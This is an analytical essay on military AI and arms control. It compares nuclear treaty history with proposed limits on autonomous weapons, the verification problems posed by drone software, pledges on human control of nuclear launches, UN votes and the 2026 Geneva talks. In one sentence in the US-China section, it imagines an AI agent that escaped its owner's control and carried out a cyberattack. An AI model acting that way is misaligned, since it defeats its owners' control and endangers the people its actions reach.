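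A company has the most leverage when its product is already part of an operation and would be slow to replace. President Trump's June memorandum aimed to reduce this leverage by barring companies from switching off AI that agencies depend on. A company could still decline to sign a contract, but the military could then turn to a competitor. Horowitz thinks open models that trail the best ones may be good enough for most military work, including autonomous systems. If so, one company's refusal would delay the Pentagon by some months but would not keep AI out of its weapons. Several leading companies would have to refuse together to have a larger effect.

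Anthropic objected to two uses of its model, but it did not oppose the competition with China. In May 2026, according to Niall Ferguson, it called for policies that would secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months in the most advanced AI. Those policies would have pushed the United States to move faster.

Companies can also decide who gets a dangerous capability first. When Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software, it gave access to more than 50 organizations, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Nobody outside a government made a comparable choice about nuclear weapons. In China, state-owned companies still lead in selling AI to the military, although CSET found that newer private suppliers play a substantial part. They seem very unlikely to publicly refuse an order from the army.

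### Learning from the differences

Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They generally agreed that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, though some saw signs of one in military AI. Many also described differences like those Horowitz lists. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful despite such differences, because most of its uses do not require the two technologies to be alike.

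One use of the nuclear comparison is to supply concepts. Deterrence theory gives precise conditions for a stable standoff, so an analyst can check which of them AI weapons meet. Hatz describes one study that combined ideas about nuclear rivalry and races between inventors. It found that closely matched competitors were especially dangerous, and that spending on safety could even raise the risk if it led a country to deploy immature systems sooner.

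Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, despite its strict security. Toby Ord, one researcher in the review, concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, since leaks would keep their rivals close behind and leave them little time. The lesson probably applies more strongly to AI, because a thief who copies a model's files has the finished product, while a spy with a bomb design still needs plutonium. Hatz argues that failed plans can also be useful. Governments once seriously discussed international control of atomic energy, which in her view makes it easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI.

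Her sample favors this conclusion. She included only works that explicitly used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so her sample was unlikely to include writers who thought the comparison was useless. She also left out works that propose extending existing treaties or law to AI-enabled weapons, so the review covers AI weapons less fully than AI in general. The review is good evidence that scholars can use the comparison in several ways, but it does not show that the comparison improved their advice.

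Niall Ferguson's essay shows how relying on an analogy can lead a writer astray. He admits that the comparison is imperfect but believes the world is entering a period like 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. He argues that because America had Mythos and China did not, Beijing might act before an American cyberattack could cripple it, perhaps by taking control of shipping to Taiwan and of the island's chip factories.

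The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, and Ferguson writes that OpenAI may already have done so. A government that expects to catch up in a year has less reason to start a war than one that expects to stay behind permanently. But American leaders who know their lead is short might feel pressure to use it quickly, and Ferguson thinks they show much less restraint than Truman did. His fear of a crisis over Taiwan is therefore reasonable, but the comparison with the 1940s is not the best argument for it.

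Many of the scholars Hatz reviewed also mention that Hiroshima gave governments a shared idea of what they had to prevent, whereas governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

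## Limits on nuclear weapons and limits on AI weapons

Governments were slow to agree on limits to nuclear weapons, even though they shared an idea of the danger. The United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years after Hiroshima to limit nuclear testing and almost twenty-seven to limit their missiles. The limits they could agree on depended on how much each had to give up and whether each could catch the other cheating. Cheating on limits to AI weapons would be much harder to catch.

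### From the Baruch Plan to the missile agreements

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a new United Nations commission with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for cheating. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

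The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, in which the United States destroyed its bombs first and inspections came later. The Americans would then have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the United States was still armed. Both governments feared the bomb, but because only the United States had it, neither order looked safe to both. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan at the end of the year, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

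The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union was a much smaller commitment. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took about half a day to arrive in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. It limited no weapons, and either side could check that it worked by sending a test message.

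The partial test ban followed in August 1963. American, British and Soviet negotiators had argued for years about inspections. Instruments could detect a nuclear explosion in the air from far away, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake, and telling them apart might require a visit to the site. The Americans wanted at least seven visits a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. So the three governments banned the tests they could check, which were those in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, and went on testing underground.

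The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was openly unequal. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons, and all the others that joined promised not to get any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment to talks on disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these other countries aren't building weapons by accounting for their nuclear material. They treat about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so they know roughly how much a plant could lose before the missing material could make a bomb. But they can only account for material at places they know about. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors uncovered the full extent of its secret weapons program only after the 1991 Gulf War.

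Rough parity mattered most in 1972, when the two superpowers first limited their arsenals. One agreement restricted defenses against missiles, and another froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union had 1,618 land-based launchers to the United States' 1,054, but the United States had more warheads and bombers, so each could accept the freeze. Each side counted the other's silos with its own satellites, and both promised not to hide their silos.

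The satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads even though both kept to the freeze. In 1979 negotiators tried to solve this with a counting rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. Later treaties let inspectors look under the nose cones. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association.

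### What an inspector could see in a drone

Software makes the hidden-warhead problem worse. Suppose a drone finds a tank, then circles until its operator approves the attack. Its camera, computer and guidance already do nearly everything an autonomous weapon needs. An engineer could remove the wait for approval by changing a few lines of code, and the drone would look the same afterward.

To verify a limit on such drones, the parties would first have to agree on which drones to count. A counting rule like the one from 1979 would treat every drone as autonomous if its owner had ever tested that type without an operator. But these tests would be harder to detect than missile tests, which are visible from space, because they can take place in a field or in a simulator. The parties could instead count every drone with a camera and a computer good enough to choose targets. That would be easier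 to check, but it would cover most of the drones armies now buy and many civilian ones.

Each country would then declare its drones, and inspectors would check a sample. The huge number of drones is less of an obstacle than it seems. If a share *q* of the stock has forbidden software and inspectors open *n* drones at random, the chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the drones break the rule, inspectors who open 300 of them will find a violation about 95 percent of the time, whether the country owns ten thousand drones or nine million. This assumes the country has declared all its drones and inspectors can recognize the forbidden software.

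Checking the software in an AI weapon is difficult because no army wants to show its code to a rival. Inspectors could instead compare fingerprints, which are short strings of characters that a standard mathematical procedure produces from a program. Any change to the program almost certainly changes the string. If both sides had approved a version of the software, an inspector could confirm without reading the code that a drone was running that version. Somebody trusted by both sides would still have to examine the approved version, and the fingerprint would show only that the software was unchanged, not how a detector responds to something new.

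The hardest problem is making sure that the weapons stay within the limit after the inspectors leave. An army could send new software to thousands of drones overnight, whereas loading extra warheads onto a whole missile force would take months, and a rival might notice and respond. The sample of 300 would therefore be much weaker evidence about the drones the morning after the inspection than on the day itself. Designers could make the limit harder to remove by building it into hardware, for instance with a chip that blocks the weapon unless it receives a signed order. But an army at war would have a strong reason to replace the chip, especially if jamming kept the orders from arriving.

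Combat footage would not settle the matter either, as the case of the Lancet shows.

### Limits that need less trust

Because software is so hard to inspect, many proposals try to reduce the danger in other ways. They differ in whether a rival can check compliance and whether a country gains anything by adopting them alone.

| Measure | Can a rival check it? | Does it help if only one side adopts it? |
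|---|---|---|
| Rules on distance and conduct | Yes, by watching | Somewhat |
| Limits on target types | Only with evidence of what chose the target | Yes, by preventing some wrongful strikes |
| Logs and inspections | Partly, if the owner cooperates | Yes, for its own investigators |
| Incident hotline | Yes, by using it | No |
| Test standards | Only if the owner shares results | Yes |
| Circuit breakers | Mostly no | Yes, if the rival does not exploit the pause |

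Rules on conduct have a good precedent. In May 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to stop some dangerous habits, such as aiming guns at each other's ships in mock attacks. Captains could see violations for themselves, so neither navy had to reveal how its ships worked. Officers from both sides met every year to discuss complaints. A similar agreement for the strait described earlier might require uncrewed craft to stay at least a kilometer from the other side's vessels, or forbid them to switch on targeting radar near the boundary. The escalation in that example began when a drone came too close, so a distance rule could have prevented it, regardless of the software. The rule would probably stop working once a war began, because neither side would want to keep its distance.

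Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area and duration. A drone limited to attacking warships in open water is far less likely to kill civilians than one that looks for armed men in a town. But if a drone kills a man in the street, an investigator would need to know whether an operator chose him as the target before calling the attack a violation.

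Logs could supply that evidence. A country worried about secrecy could keep the log of each attack and give a neutral body only its cryptographic fingerprint. After a disputed strike, the country could release the log, and the neutral body could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had edited it since. This would not prove that the original log was accurate. A one-way attack drone would also have to transmit its log before it exploded, which jamming often prevents. The method would work better for ships, air defenses and targeting systems like Maven, which survive an attack and keep their records.

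Test standards would mainly help the country that adopts them. Armies could agree to test each weapon in snow, against decoys and with a broken radio link before using it, but they would be reluctant to publish the results, since the failures would show an enemy how to defeat the weapon. They could share their test methods without the results, and rivals might do so willingly because neither wants the other's weapons to start a war by accident.

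Circuit breakers, modeled on trading halts, would stop a system until a person approved further action. The Arms Control Association proposes similar "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. It also wants militaries to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. The reports would be easier to obtain than the audits, because audits would give outsiders access to some of the most secret systems any country has.

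### Promises about nuclear launches

Governments have come closest to agreeing on limits for AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Their statement is political and not legally binding. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses it as "low-hanging fruit," arguing that leaders are very unlikely to hand that decision to AI anyway.

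Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have now said something similar, though their statements differ, according to the Arms Control Association's July 2026 factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration reaffirmed the American commitment in May 2026. Russia states that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

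The word "informing" makes the Western promise broader than the 2024 Biden-Xi statement. If software reports an incoming attack and recommends a reply, and a president approves it within six minutes, the Biden-Xi statement is satisfied because a person made the decision. It is much less clear whether people were sufficiently involved in informing that decision. Even the Soviet Dead Hand might have satisfied the Biden-Xi statement, since an officer in a bunker made the final choice. Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that the phrase "in the loop" has historically covered people who verify and analyze what the warning systems report, as well as the person who orders a launch. Petrov was verifying and analyzing warnings in 1983.

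The remaining two countries are Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea, whose 2022 announcement of automatic retaliation conflicts with the principle. According to the factsheet, the major nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and are not actively discussing how to implement or enforce the principle. In any case, a rival would find it nearly impossible to check a promise about who makes a decision inside a bunker.

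### Votes at the United Nations

Most of the same governments resisted when other countries tried to turn these promises into a common demand. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI. Nine countries voted against it, according to the United Nations. They included six of the nine nuclear-armed countries: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

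They probably objected to the scope of the text, not to human control of a launch. The resolution covers command and communications systems, which also include warning sensors and data links, where militaries do want AI. It also ties its demands to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Still, the vote supports the finding in *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) that national positions remain unclear.

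Votes on autonomous weapons have been more lopsided. The *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), on the Assembly's disarmament committee, lists Russia and India among the five countries that opposed the first resolution and China among the eight that abstained. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, gives later committee counts in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly's count is in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the committee also voted on military AI in general.

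| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons | Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons | Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons | Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI in general | Committee, November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command | Committee, November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |
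| AI in nuclear command | Full Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots. Like the earlier ones, it is not binding. Support has hardly changed in three years. The campaign has enough votes to pass these resolutions, but it most needs to persuade a handful of large military powers.

Those powers have also given limited support to the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a separate series that any government can attend. At the 2024 summit in South Korea, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". At the next one, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The United States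 had earlier promoted its own voluntary guidelines, the Political Declaration on the Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

### Five days and a night in Geneva

Talks on binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In early September 2026 they agreed on a text that defines the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A day earlier, diplomats were unsure whether they would reach any agreement, Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026).

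The parties met again on 16 November for the review conference they hold about every five years. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations.

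*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but news agencies' reports agree with him on the outcome. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements." At about 2:00 a.m., they offered to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate," and the text did not mention prohibitions.

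The conference therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while Løvold thinks countries that want real rules must now look elsewhere. Even if Russia had accepted "negotiate," it could have used the consensus rule to veto the finished protocol, so the supporters probably lost less than the fight over that verb suggests. They did lose a commitment that they could have held Russia to in public.

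Countries that prefer existing law to a new treaty reasonably point out that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, and that these laws apply to autonomous weapons too. Some also fear that a treaty would bind only the countries that obey it. But existing law does not specify how often a target detector may be wrong, or how long a person must examine a target before approving an attack. Two armies could both claim to obey the law while one gave its officers ten minutes for each target and the other gave them twenty seconds.

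Russia accepts human control over weapons with AI as "an important constraint," according to the Arms Control Association. But it opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define the term. Many terms had no clear legal definition until negotiators wrote one into a treaty, so the lack of a definition is more a reason to negotiate than to refuse.

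China's position is less clear. In a 2025 white paper it called for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, however, it described the weapons it considered unacceptable by five features: they are lethal, work without any human control, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. If a ban covered only weapons with all five features, it would allow a swarm with a working off switch, and China could sincerely support it while keeping nearly everything it displayed in Beijing.

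A group of countries could write a treaty outside the CCW, as others did with landmines in 1997 after the CCW failed to ban them. That treaty led many governments to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons that the main producers didn't join would face the same pressure, probably sooner, since Ukraine already depends on drones that finish attacks by themselves.

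### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made some progress on their own. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. After Xi visited Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

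These political agreements do not limit any weapon. In the official text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries promise an exchange about "risks and benefits" in November and a channel for AI "incidents," but the quoted text does not define an incident. The word could cover a collision between drones, a cyberattack by an AI agent that escaped its owner's control, or only civilian accidents. If the channel does not cover military systems, the planned memorandum would have to cover them.

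A hotline also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even when someone answers, a hotline is too slow to interrupt weapons that react to each other every two seconds. It could still help in the next hour, when each government wants to know whether the other meant to attack. A message such as "our boat fired because of a fault, and we have switched off the others" would be more believable if the two sides had already agreed on how to report faults and what evidence to send.

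### Whether agreement needs a near-disaster

Many people conclude from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that governments will restrain a dangerous weapon only after it has nearly destroyed them. The hotline and the test ban both came within a year of the crisis, and Kennedy and Khrushchev plainly found it easier to compromise afterward.

The rest of the record fits this lesson poorly. The Baruch Plan failed despite the disaster at Hiroshima. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came six years after the Cuban missile crisis and owed more to the fear that many more countries would soon have the bomb. The missile agreements came ten years after the crisis, once the Soviet Union had caught up and each side could count the other's silos by satellite. In 1967 governments agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, although nobody had yet done so. Petrov's false alarm in 1983 came about as close to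 disaster as a warning error can, but it produced no agreement at the time because the Soviet government kept it secret.

In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. But those lasers were not very important to any military, and the ban left armies free to use lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. The ban shows that early agreement is possible, but it doesn't make agreement on autonomous weapons likely, because those are already useful. A narrow ban might have better prospects, such as one on autonomous weapons that target people, or on any automatic link between AI and a nuclear launch.

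Governments might also learn less from a near-disaster with AI than they did from the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew who had put missiles where, but after an exchange of fire between two automated forces, each government could blame the other's software. People are still arguing about what part AI played in the strike on the school in Minab, even though it involved only one country's systems. Agreements to keep logs and report incidents would therefore be of little use unless governments made them before the disaster.

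The Cuban missile crisis also led to a test ban partly because diplomats had prepared. Talks on a ban had begun in 1958, after fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and alarmed people around the world. The Americans and British had proposed a draft partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, so much of the work was done by the time the two leaders were willing to sign. A text written in Geneva by 2028 could help in the same way, even if Russia blocks it at first.
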